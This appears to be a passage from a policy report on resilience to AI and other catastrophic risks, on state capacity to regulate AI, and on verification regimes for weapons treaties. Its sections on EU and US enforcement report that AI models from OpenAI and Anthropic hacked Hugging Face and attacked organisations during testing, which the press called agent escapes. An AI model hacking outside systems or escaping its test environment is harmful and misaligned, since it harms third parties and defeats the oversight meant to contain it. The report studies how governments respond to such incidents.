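The runner-up has the same 5 per cent advantage in every future, but it matters much more in some than in others. If the runner-up starts five years late, it catches up about 105 years after the winner's start in the mildest future, but only about ten years after it in the future with a small net benefit. Where AI brings a small net loss, the advantage turns a yearly loss into a yearly gain. In the worst future, both lose heavily, and a 5 per cent advantage is far too small to prevent this.

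Jackson concludes that resilience can be a source of competitive advantage, which he finds missing from the AI strategies of the United States, China and the European Union. The comparison suggests that a country's resilience is distinct from the value of improving it. A finance ministry might reasonably spend little on resilience if it expected the mildest future, but that expectation would not justify giving the country a higher resilience score.

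Jackson's paper does not fully separate resilience from hazard. Its futures differ in the costs that societies bear, and those costs already depend on how well societies cope. A firestorm might come from very dangerous AI or from ordinary AI in a badly prepared world. Jackson also assumes the 5 per cent advantage without estimating what a government would have to do to get it. A stricter design would specify details of the incidents, such as how many AI agents failed and which systems they controlled, and then calculate the costs for countries with different defences.

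### Resilience to what?

Simons and colleagues maintain that resilience is always resilience to a particular threat. If so, it might seem impossible to assess resilience separately from hazard.

INFORM's own indicators partly support the objection. The index counts a large number of internet users as coping capacity, because warnings of a flood, for example, travel faster in a connected country. But the *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* counts national reliance on digital services as a vulnerability to cyberattack. Both are sensible, so a score that ignored the type of hazard could not get both cases right.

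But the objection shows only that an assessor has to name the hazard. It does not show that the assessor has to estimate how likely the hazard is. If there are several possible shocks, the expected loss is

Expected loss = *P*(1) × *L*(1) + *P*(2) × *L*(2) + …

where *P*(1) is the probability of the first shock and *L*(1) is the loss if it happens. Resilience is about the *L* terms. Each depends on which shock is under discussion, and this is the sense in which resilience is always resilience to something. None of them requires a value for *P*. Two people who put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 1 per cent and 30 per cent can still agree that a country would run out of hospital beds in the third week of one.

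Assessing resilience still requires some judgment about the hazard, because somebody has to choose which shocks to test and how severe to make them. Nobody would pay to test a country against a threat that everyone considers impossible. Assessors can at least publish their choices and let others add scenarios.

Intelligent adversaries pose a more serious difficulty. Unlike earthquakes, terrorists and hackers look for weak targets, and a hostile AI system might do so as well. If a government protects its power grid, attackers may turn to its water supply. *P* then depends on *L*, because improving one defence changes the probability of other attacks. The estimates of loss remain valid, but analysts have to re-estimate the probabilities after defences change before combining the two.

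Resilience researchers also distinguish between specified and general resilience. Specified resilience is the ability of a particular system to withstand a particular shock, such as a hospital network facing ransomware. General resilience is the ability to deal with shocks of all kinds, including unforeseen ones. This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in Simons and colleagues, who tie resilience to a given threat but also value it for helping people recover from surprises that nobody specified.

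Common scenarios measure specified resilience, meaning resilience to the shocks they include, and can give false comfort about other shocks. The US Federal Reserve's main stress scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had not been among the banks tested, failed after a sharp rise in rates reduced the value of its bonds. A bank could have passed the 2022 test and still been vulnerable to rising rates. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter et al.) treats this as a central difficulty for AI. It divides catastrophes into those that have been observed, those that have only been imagined and those that nobody has yet imagined. Writing more scenarios moves some events out of the third group, but others will always remain there.

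General resilience is harder to demonstrate, because every test has to use a particular shock. The best available approach is to test the same institutions against several very different scenarios. Suppose one country would lose 1 per cent of a year's output in a pandemic, 12 per cent in a long blackout and 12 per cent if AI agents disrupted its payment system, while another would lose 5 per cent in each case. The first country has greater specified resilience to pandemics, but there is more reason for confidence in the second's ability to handle a shock that was not tested, especially if the same few strengths explain all three of its results. Such strengths might include officials with clear authority to act, money they can spend quickly, spare staff, and a public that believes what officials say.

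## What shows that a government has the capacity to act?

Political scientists call a state's ability to carry out its goals and policies "state capacity." They have scored nearly every country on it, and those scores are a sensible place to start. But an assessor can learn little from a general score about whether a government could halt a dangerous AI experiment or close an unsafe laboratory, so narrower indicators are needed too.

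### General measures

One of the most popular measures is the World Bank's Government Effectiveness score, which covers more than 200 economies. It records perceptions of public services, the civil service, how the government makes and carries out policy, and the credibility of its decisions. The Bank compiles it from existing data. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* that this score and five related ones draw on 35 outside sources: 14 surveys of households or firms and 21 expert assessments.

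The Bank first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 0.33. It then averages the answers within each source, so that a source with many questions gets no extra weight. Finally, a statistical model treats each source as a noisy signal of the government's true quality, *g*:

*y* = α + β(*g* + ε)

Here *y* is the source's rating, α and β adjust for the way that source uses its scale, and ε is the error. Sources with a smaller error variance, σ², get more weight. The estimates usually fall between −2.5 and 2.5, and each has a standard deviation of

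SD = 1 / √(1 + sum of 1/σ² over all sources)

If a country has four sources, each with an error variance of 0.5, the standard deviation of its estimate is 1/√9, or 0.33. The Bank's 90 per cent margin of error is 1.64 times that, or about 0.55 either way. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies within that margin. With twelve such sources, the margin would shrink to 0.33.

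These margins make many comparisons between countries inconclusive. Across the Bank's six governance indicators, more than 60 per cent of country pairs differed significantly in 2024, but the rest were too close to rank with confidence. Changes over time are even harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024, 65 per cent of economies raised their Government Effectiveness score, but only about 7 per cent improved by more than the margins of error could explain. The margins are also accurate only if the sources' errors are independent. If all the experts overrate a government because of its reputation, their ratings will agree and the margin will be too narrow.

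Perceptions have an advantage over a checklist of laws, because a government cannot raise its score just by passing a law that nobody enforces. But the score is too broad and changes too slowly to track fast-moving technology. Most respondents have experience of schools, permits or tax offices, and hardly any have dealt with an agency that tests AI models. When a source publishes only every few years, the Bank carries its last data forward. A government could open or close an AI institute without visibly changing its score, and Jiang and colleagues themselves advise against using the indicators to judge specific reforms.

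Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, rely less on reputation and combine 21 indicators of a state's ability to raise taxes, keep order and administer its territory. These include tax revenue as a share of the economy, the number of police officers per 1,000 people and how often the state holds a census. Their model treats each indicator as an imperfect measure of one hidden quantity, capacity. They also tried to estimate two or three separate kinds of capacity, but only the model with a single kind gave stable results. This suggests that states that are strong in one area tend to be strong in others, which is some reason to take general capacity seriously. However, a single score cannot identify a state that collects taxes well and regulates laboratories badly.

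Hanson and Sigman's estimates of state capacity run from 1960 to 2015, so they predate every AI regulator discussed below. The copy at Our World in Data (2026) still ended in 2015 as of July 2026. Some of the indicators also reflect hazard as well as capacity. Hanson and Sigman count military spending and personnel as signs of capacity, but acknowledge that a large army may be a sign of war or insecurity.

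They deliberately measure what a state could do, regardless of what it chooses to do, so they reject infant mortality as an indicator because a capable government may not prioritize reducing it. But assessing resilience also requires looking at priorities. A rich, well-run country could score near the top without employing anyone who can evaluate an AI model. A low general score is therefore a good warning sign, but a high score is only weak evidence that a government could handle a catastrophic technological risk.

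### Legal power on paper and in use

Counting the laws that let an agency demand documents, enter a laboratory or suspend an AI model is a first step in assessing whether a government can obtain information about a dangerous activity and stop it, but the count can overstate or understate that capacity. In 2026, it would have overstated the European Union's capacity and understated that of the United States.

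Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots and AI agents. It can demand information, investigate, restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. Two disclosures from July provide a test case for these powers. OpenAI said its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude models had attacked three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies told the Commission before they told the public. The Commission sent them formal requests for information in October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that by early December the Commission was planning to open proceedings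 that month or in January.

The Commission may not have power over the activity that caused the trouble. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read it differently, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A checklist would have "yes" for legal power under either reading, but the Commission cannot act on such incidents at all if the lawyers are right, and can act only after a model has got out if the official is right. Acting at that point is useful for response but does little for prevention.

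A government may be able to act even when a checklist of its legal powers suggests that it can't. In the United States, Representative Lori Trahan complained that no federal agency had clear authority to step in when something went wrong with AI, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. Yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

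The department restored access for some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The order never appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. It reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on controls meant for military intelligence. An assessor would not have thought to list either as an AI law.

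Using a power is better evidence of capacity than having it, which shows only that officials are allowed to act. When a government uses a power, it shows that someone is willing to decide, that the order reaches the people who run the system, and that they obey it. In June 2026 all of this happened within about a day. Use also exposes defects that are hard to see on paper. A rule written to keep technology from foreigners was so broad that it cut off Americans too.

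But one successful use of the power does not show that the decision was right, or that the power would work against someone else. Anthropic complied even though it disagreed, and another company might have gone to court. The government also cannot use a letter to recall a model that people have already downloaded, and the leading Chinese models are available to download.

How often a government uses a power is also a poor indicator, because a credible power may rarely need to be used. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners after the government asked it to. A count of formal orders would miss this second intervention. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, suspects that AI companies comply because resisting would be worse for them.

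### Staff, money and access

An assessor could measure how many specialists a government employs, how long it takes to fill vacancies and how many people managers could reassign in an emergency. Headcounts mislead because skills are not interchangeable. Twenty experts on AI and cyberattacks would be little help in judging whether a model can assist someone making a biological virus.

An agency's published work is better evidence of its capacity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government, judged in May 2026 that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the most advanced models. In July it found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released only in mid-June, was comparable to an American one from about six months earlier. CAISI evidently has people who can assess an advanced model quickly. But anyone can download GLM-5.2, so that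 evaluation is no evidence that CAISI could get access to a model whose developer wanted to keep it private.

The most useful budget figure may be the amount that officials can spend in an emergency without new legislation. Total budgets are easy to count but can mislead, because governments announce money that they later spend slowly or badly. Jiang and colleagues cite research finding that public health spending reduced child mortality only in countries with strong governance. The purpose of the money also matters. Resilience grants from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, could pay for useful research but would do little to protect hospitals and power stations.

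Evaluators could measure their access to AI models by the number of models they test before release, the days they get for each, and whether they can test with the safeguards switched off. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies for up to 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. For biotechnology, the equivalent is the right to enter laboratories and see their records.

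A good score for access can mislead, as the Fable case shows. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and several private groups spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test the model's safeguards. Yet the warning that led to the June order came from a company. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), citing CNN, identifies the company as Amazon. Whether the flaw was serious is disputed, but the government did not learn of it through its own access.

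Access before release can also come too late, because the hacking incidents OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July took place during testing. After those incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that voluntary reports from companies had proved insufficient. He called for powers to investigate serious incidents and for more visibility into the models companies use internally.

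Even excellent testing mainly improves a government's knowledge of the hazard. In *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that three years of testing had left Britain uniquely well placed to understand the risks. He also called testing "good but clearly insufficient" and said that countries had to strengthen their defences. Many governments have not yet begun testing. In a preliminary report covered by The Indian Express in July, a United Nations scientific panel described the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI as "embryonic".

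### Coordination and independence

Coordination matters because a technological catastrophe would involve more than one ministry's responsibilities. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, found that New Zealand's departments were busy with daily work, that each thought its own risks important, and that nobody was accountable for many of the threats that cut across departments. Counting committees, joint plans and lead agencies may not show how well a government coordinates, because a committee can meet for years without settling who decides, and a long list of committees may be a sign of confusion.

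The June executive order gave tasks to several US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Commerce Department then acted outside this framework and imposed controls on a model that other officials had helped to test. Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models* reports that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March. When the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic "to ensure alignment across the US Government". Agencies that coordinated well would have reached that agreement before Commerce imposed the controls. An exercise could test coordination by measuring how many hours it takes for one official to be able to give a company a binding answer.

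Measurable signs of a regulator's independence from industry include who funds it, who can dismiss its head, how soon its staff may take industry jobs, and whether it can publish findings without a company's consent. Japan's nuclear regulators before Fukushima would have failed some of these tests. A regulator can pass them all and still depend on companies for information. In the Fable case, that information came from Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and has its own commercial interests. Strict independence rules can also make it harder to hire experts, because many of the people who best understand advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it.

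An agency that is independent of industry may still do what politicians want. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the June order was meant less to protect safety than to punish a company with which the administration had been feuding. The commentary offered no proof, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had little basis for ruling the suspicion out.

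### Speed and continuity

The simplest indicator of speed is the time from a warning to a decision. By this measure, the United States was much faster than the EU in 2026. The Commerce Department acted within days of the models' release, while the European Commission had known of the hacking incidents for at least four months without opening proceedings.

The comparison is unfair because the department believed it faced a present danger, while the Commission was examining incidents that had already happened. A fast decision can also be a bad one. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same software flaws as Fable. If so, the order made nobody much safer and deprived hundreds of millions of people of a product. If the government was right, even one more day of access might have been dangerous. Neither side has described the technical changes that ended the dispute, so the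 public cannot tell which side was right. Assessors should therefore record both how long a government takes to act and how long it takes to correct a mistake. If the June order was a mistake, correcting it took 18 days.

Continuity across changes of government is easier to measure. An assessor can check whether an agency rests on a statute or only an executive order, how many years its budget covers, and whether its head's term extends past an election. Boyd and Wilson warn that short election cycles obstruct long-term planning and can undermine plans already in progress.

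An agency's name is a poor guide to whether its work continues. The Trump administration rescinded earlier orders on AI oversight and turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, moving its focus from safety to security. An indicator based on names would record the old institute's closure but miss the evaluations that CAISI went on to publish. The British institute kept testing models when a Labour government replaced a Conservative one, which is better evidence of continuity than anything in its founding documents. In June 2026, the Trump administration set up what Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for the most advanced models. That framework has not yet been through a change of administration, and a later president could rescind it as easily as Trump rescinded the earlier orders.

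### Form without function

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in developing countries, found that states can copy the form of an institution without its function. They call this isomorphic mimicry, after the harmless snakes that gain protection by looking like venomous ones. A government might pass a model procurement law or open an anti-corruption commission because foreign donors reward such reforms. Donors can easily see the law but have much more trouble seeing whether officials behave differently. The government therefore gains money and legitimacy without improving anything, which removes the pressure to improve. If outsiders believe the new agency works, they may also give it more work than it can handle, and it may collapse.

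Countries can easily copy the form of an AI safety institute. They can announce one, appoint a director and send delegates to international meetings before anybody has tested a model. LawAI's commentary on Germany's new AI Security Institute begins with a section headed "Virtual beginnings and open questions". This doesn't prove mimicry, since every institution is new at some point, but a checklist that records only whether an institute exists would rate the German institute the same as the British one. A biosafety committee that has never refused or changed an experiment raises a similar doubt.

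Assessors can look for results that an institution without the capacity to act could not produce, such as a rejected application or a test report that a company did not want to see. If an institution is too new to have a record, they could give it a task whose answer they already know. For example, they might give several institutes the same AI model, secretly trained to have one dangerous skill, and see which institutes find it.

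### Capacity without accountability

A government scores better on all these indicators if it is more powerful, but a powerful government may itself create the hazard. The Soviet Union had plenty of expert staff, money and continuity, and used them to run a vast secret biological weapons programme. Hanson and Sigman exclude from their measure what the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power, which is what rulers can do without negotiating with the rest of society. Excluding it makes sense for studying capacity separately from democracy, but it also means that a dictatorship can score very well.

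The same worry applies to AI. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank, argues that a government that vets models before release could extract concessions unrelated to safety from companies. The UN panel warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". Boyd and Wilson add that most government bodies are not responsible for monitoring risks that come from the government.

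Keeping the state weak does not solve the problem, because a state that cannot threaten anyone also cannot stop a reckless company. Even Anthropic, when it protested against the June order, said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is based on statute and technical facts, transparent and fair. De Mooy similarly distinguishes a governance process, which has published thresholds, time limits and accountability, from discretion, which depends on relationships and politics. Governments can publish the rules without revealing their secrets. For decades, American export controls publicly stated which encryption key lengths they covered, while the assessment methods stayed classified.

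The framework that followed the June executive order does not meet this standard. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered.

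Indicators of accountability would make such differences visible. The two cases of 2026 compare as follows:

| Indicator | US order against Anthropic | EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Public legal basis | Unpublished letter; basis known only from press reports | Published law, though its scope is in dispute |
| Reasons that the company can contest | No specific details in the letter | Requests for information; no formal case yet |
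| Public account of the result | Technical changes undisclosed | No result yet |
| Time from warning to action | Days | Months |

As the last row shows, accountability can slow a government down. The delay could be serious in an emergency, but a government can limit it by acting first and explaining soon afterwards. For example, a law could let an agency suspend an AI model or a laboratory at once, with the order lapsing after 14 days unless the agency published its reasons and an independent reviewer agreed. Accountability can also strengthen capacity, since an order with a clear legal basis is more likely to be upheld in court.

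Assessors should report accountability beside capacity and not average the two, because in an average, high capacity would offset weak accountability. The World Bank already publishes separate scores for Voice and Accountability and Government Effectiveness, and declines to merge them. The Voice and Accountability score is only a rough substitute for the indicators above. In its 2025 revision, the Bank kept political indicators only if research linked them to economic or development outcomes, and it dropped those on freedom of association and assembly because the evidence for such a link was modest. Judging whether a society can restrain a government that has dangerous technology requires different evidence, such as whether courts have ever overturned a security order or whether legislators have seen the rules that officials apply.

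## What shows that a verification regime would catch violations?

Courts and legislators can restrain their own government but not a foreign one, so states that agree to limit a dangerous technology need another way to check on each other. They use a verification regime, which consists of the declarations, monitoring, inspections and follow-up by which one party checks whether another is keeping its commitments.

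The number of violations a regime has found is a poor measure of its quality, because a regime that has found none may be monitoring states that comply, or it may be missing every violation. An assessor has to look at each step of the verification process and estimate how likely a violation is to pass undetected.

### From declaration to response

Most regimes work in the same order. A state declares its relevant sites, materials and activities. Cameras, seals and other equipment monitor those sites between visits, and inspectors go there to compare the declaration with what they find. Analysts combine the results with other evidence, such as satellite images. An official body then judges whether the state has complied, and other states decide how to respond. Each step suggests at least one indicator:

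| Step | Indicator | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Coverage | What share of the relevant sites and materials does the regime include? |
| Monitoring | Time to detection | How long after a violation begins would anyone notice? |
| Inspection | Access rights | Where may inspectors go, and how soon? |
| Analysis | Probability of detection | What share of violations would the evidence reveal? |
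| Analysis | False alarms | How often would the regime suspect a state that had complied? |
| Judgment | Independence | Can the accused state or its allies block a finding? |
| Response | Consequences | What have other states done after past findings? |

Access rights are a structural indicator, because assessors can read them in the text of the agreement. The probability of detection, the time to detection and the rate of false alarms are performance indicators, which assessors can measure only from tests or experience.

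Averaging the scores for the steps would be misleading, because a violation must pass through all of them to lead to action. Suppose a regime covers 80 per cent of the relevant sites, detects 60 per cent of violations at those sites, and acts on half of the violations it detects. If violations were spread evenly across sites, the chance that one led to action would be 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 24 per cent, whereas the average of the three figures is 63 per cent.

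Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a violator who wants to avoid detection will take the route where detection is least likely. If a regime would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent at hidden ones, its real chance of catching such a violator is close to 20 per cent.

### The nuclear standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear programmes since the early 1960s, and its system of safeguards is the most developed example of verification. The agency begins with the amount of material that matters. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which nobody can rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. It also estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need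 to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb if everything else were ready. The agency's traditional timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should detect a sudden diversion, follow roughly from these times:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for compounds | 1 month |
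| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

A state that already had the metal could finish the parts in about ten days, well within the month that the detection goal allows. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA may also accept longer detection times in a state where it has found no undeclared material or activities.

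The agency uses these figures to set an inspection goal for each facility. The goal's quantity component requires enough checking to conclude that nobody diverted a significant quantity over an accounting period, usually a year. Its timeliness component requires checks frequent enough to conclude that nobody took that much at once. According to the American think tank FDD (2017), in 2000 the IAEA evaluated its own work by whether it had met each component, with more emphasis on quantity.

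This is a much better indicator than the number of inspections because the target is based on an explanation of how the harm would happen. An agency could double its inspections and still fall short if it visited the wrong plants. To use this method, a new regime would first have to work out how much of something is dangerous and how quickly a violator could use it.

The IAEA met its goals in Iraq but missed a weapons programme. Until 1991 its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order, while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. The failure was in coverage, so better inspection of the declared material would not have helped. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 model for an additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information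 and wider access. For a state that has accepted one, the IAEA can draw what it calls a broader conclusion, that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but only if it has found no sign of diversion or of undeclared production or material anywhere in the state.

Coverage still varies a great deal between countries, which a count of participants doesn't show. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For India, Israel and Pakistan, it could conclude only that the items under safeguards had remained in peaceful use. For the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, its conclusion covered selected facilities.

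The North Korean case shows that a verification regime can detect a violation and still fail to stop it. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. The agency's board found the country in breach of its obligations in 1993 and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. An assessor should rate the inspectors highly for detection but give the states that received their findings a low rating for enforcement.

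### How likely is an inspection to find anything?

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so the probability of detection depends on how many they visit and how often they overlook a violation. If 10 of a regime's 1,000 declared sites are in violation and inspectors visit 200 at random, each violating site has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a visit. The chance that all ten escape is about 0.8 to the power of ten, or 11 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one, assuming they notice every violation at the sites they visit.

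That assumes they never miss anything. If they overlook a violation half the time, each violating site has only a 10 per cent chance of detection, and the chance of catching at least one falls to about 65 per cent. In general,

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)^*v*

where *f* is the fraction of sites inspected, *d* is the chance that an inspection reveals a violation if there is one, and *v* is the number of sites in violation. (The formula is a close approximation when there are many sites.) The result is very sensitive to *v*:

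| Sites in violation | Inspectors never miss | Inspectors miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 65% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |

The bottom row matters most for catastrophic risks, because one laboratory or data centre could be enough to cause a catastrophe. An inspectorate that is good at finding a widespread programme may be bad at finding a single site, so a probability of detection means little unless the assessor states which violation it applies to. If inspectors drew a new sample every year, their chance of finding the single site would rise from 10 per cent in one year to 41 per cent over five, but this would help only if the violator needed that long to do harm.

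Good information can improve detection more than extra inspectors can. Suppose that tips and satellite images let analysts narrow the search to 250 sites, including the one in violation. The same 200 visits would then have an 80 per cent chance of including that site, and a 40 per cent chance of detecting the violation if inspectors still missed half the violations at sites they visited.

The hardest number to establish is *d*. In one IAEA example, an inspection of fresh fuel is designed to have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a gross defect. That figure is a planning target, and an inspectorate may do better or worse in practice. A supervisor can measure *d* with a blind exercise, by planting discrepancies at some sites and counting how many the inspectors report.

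False alarms also limit what inspectors can do. If they wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the honest sites they visit, 200 visits will produce about four false alarms. If ten of the 1,000 sites are violating the rules and inspectors miss half of the violators they visit, the same visits will produce about one correct alarm. Four in five accusations would be wrong, and governments might soon ignore them.

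No formula determines how much certainty a verification regime needs. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban needed inspections on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven, but neither figure came from a seismologist. If there had been 100 ambiguous tremors in a year and one had been a test, inspecting seven at random would have had a 7 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting three a 3 per cent chance. The negotiators were disputing how much doubt and how much espionage each side would tolerate. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

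### Chemical inspections and biological promises

The treaties on chemical and biological weapons impose similar bans but differ greatly in how states can check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Its inspectors watched members destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. In a normal year, they also carry out about 240 inspections across the roughly 5,000 chemical plants subject to inspection. The average plant therefore has roughly a 5 per cent chance of a visit that year, although the OPCW inspects the most dangerous kinds of plant more often.

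Members can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice. No member has ever done so. This could mean that the threat of inspection deters violations or that governments find such a demand too provocative to make. The regime would get full marks on a checklist of access rights in either case.

Syria severely tested the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 2013. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to destroy. Inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration, and international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin in 2017. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The convention eliminated most of a large arsenal and exposed Syria's deception about the rest, but its members responded slowly and mildly, given that Syria had used chemical weapons on its own people.

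The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. One of the five was originally the Soviet Union, which had helped draft the treaty and was one of its depositary governments.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation, provided cover for much of the work. The programme came to employ tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague for military use. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the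 site. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty came into force. The regime had failed on access rights, time to detection and independence.

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects including high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. About 70 states filed them in 2011 and about 100 in 2023, out of more than 180 members. The number of declarations is a weak indicator because nobody checks them, and the Soviet Union filed them while running a secret biological weapons programme.

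In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations, visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not reliably catch violations and would expose commercial secrets and defensive research. The talks then collapsed.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had settled almost all the points on what future discussions of verification should cover, but not whether any resulting arrangements could be legally binding, a point on which the United States had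 raised questions.

The percentage overstates how close the treaty is to verification. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block the report, and members need not honour their agreement on individual paragraphs if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. Even a complete agreement would lead to another working group on verification, not directly to inspections. CBW Events (2026) noted in February that delegates had also approved a larger role for the treaty's small support unit but left the number of staff blank. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement. The group's final session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

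CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the wide spread of biological weapons that many people had feared. This is evidence that most states accept the prohibition, but it does not show that the treaty could catch a state that violates it.

### Can anyone verify biology?

Sceptics argue that biology lacks the features that make nuclear safeguards work. Uranium and plutonium are rare, hard to produce and easy to weigh. Bacteria and viruses reproduce, so a tiny sample can become a large stock, and no threshold quantity can serve the purpose that 8 kilograms of plutonium serves in nuclear safeguards. Thousands of legitimate laboratories use equipment that can make both vaccines and weapons, so an inspector who finds a fermenter learns almost nothing about its owner's intentions. On this view, a weak inspection regime would be worse than none, because honest states would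 reveal their secrets and dishonest ones would appear compliant.

Supporters of verification reply that a regime doesn't have to find every test tube, because a state that wants a military arsenal needs production plants, testing grounds, storage and trained staff, which all leave evidence. Iraq is their best example. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain where the material had gone, and in 1995 it admitted that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had succeeded by accounting for supplies, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

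Iraq had just lost a war, however, and the inspectors had powers that no state would grant voluntarily. Even so, they needed four years to expose the programme. The Iraqi case therefore supports only the claim that determined inspectors with wide access can expose a large state programme. It gives little reason to expect that they would find a small team with a single laboratory, and the sceptics' doubts on that point are well founded. Advances in biology may also make such a team more dangerous. At the August meeting, the working group's chair pointed to recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

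The two sides disagree partly because they have different violations in mind. An assessor could score a biological regime separately on detecting a national arsenal and on detecting a small secret project, and the first score might be respectable even if the second were close to zero.

### What an AI agreement would check

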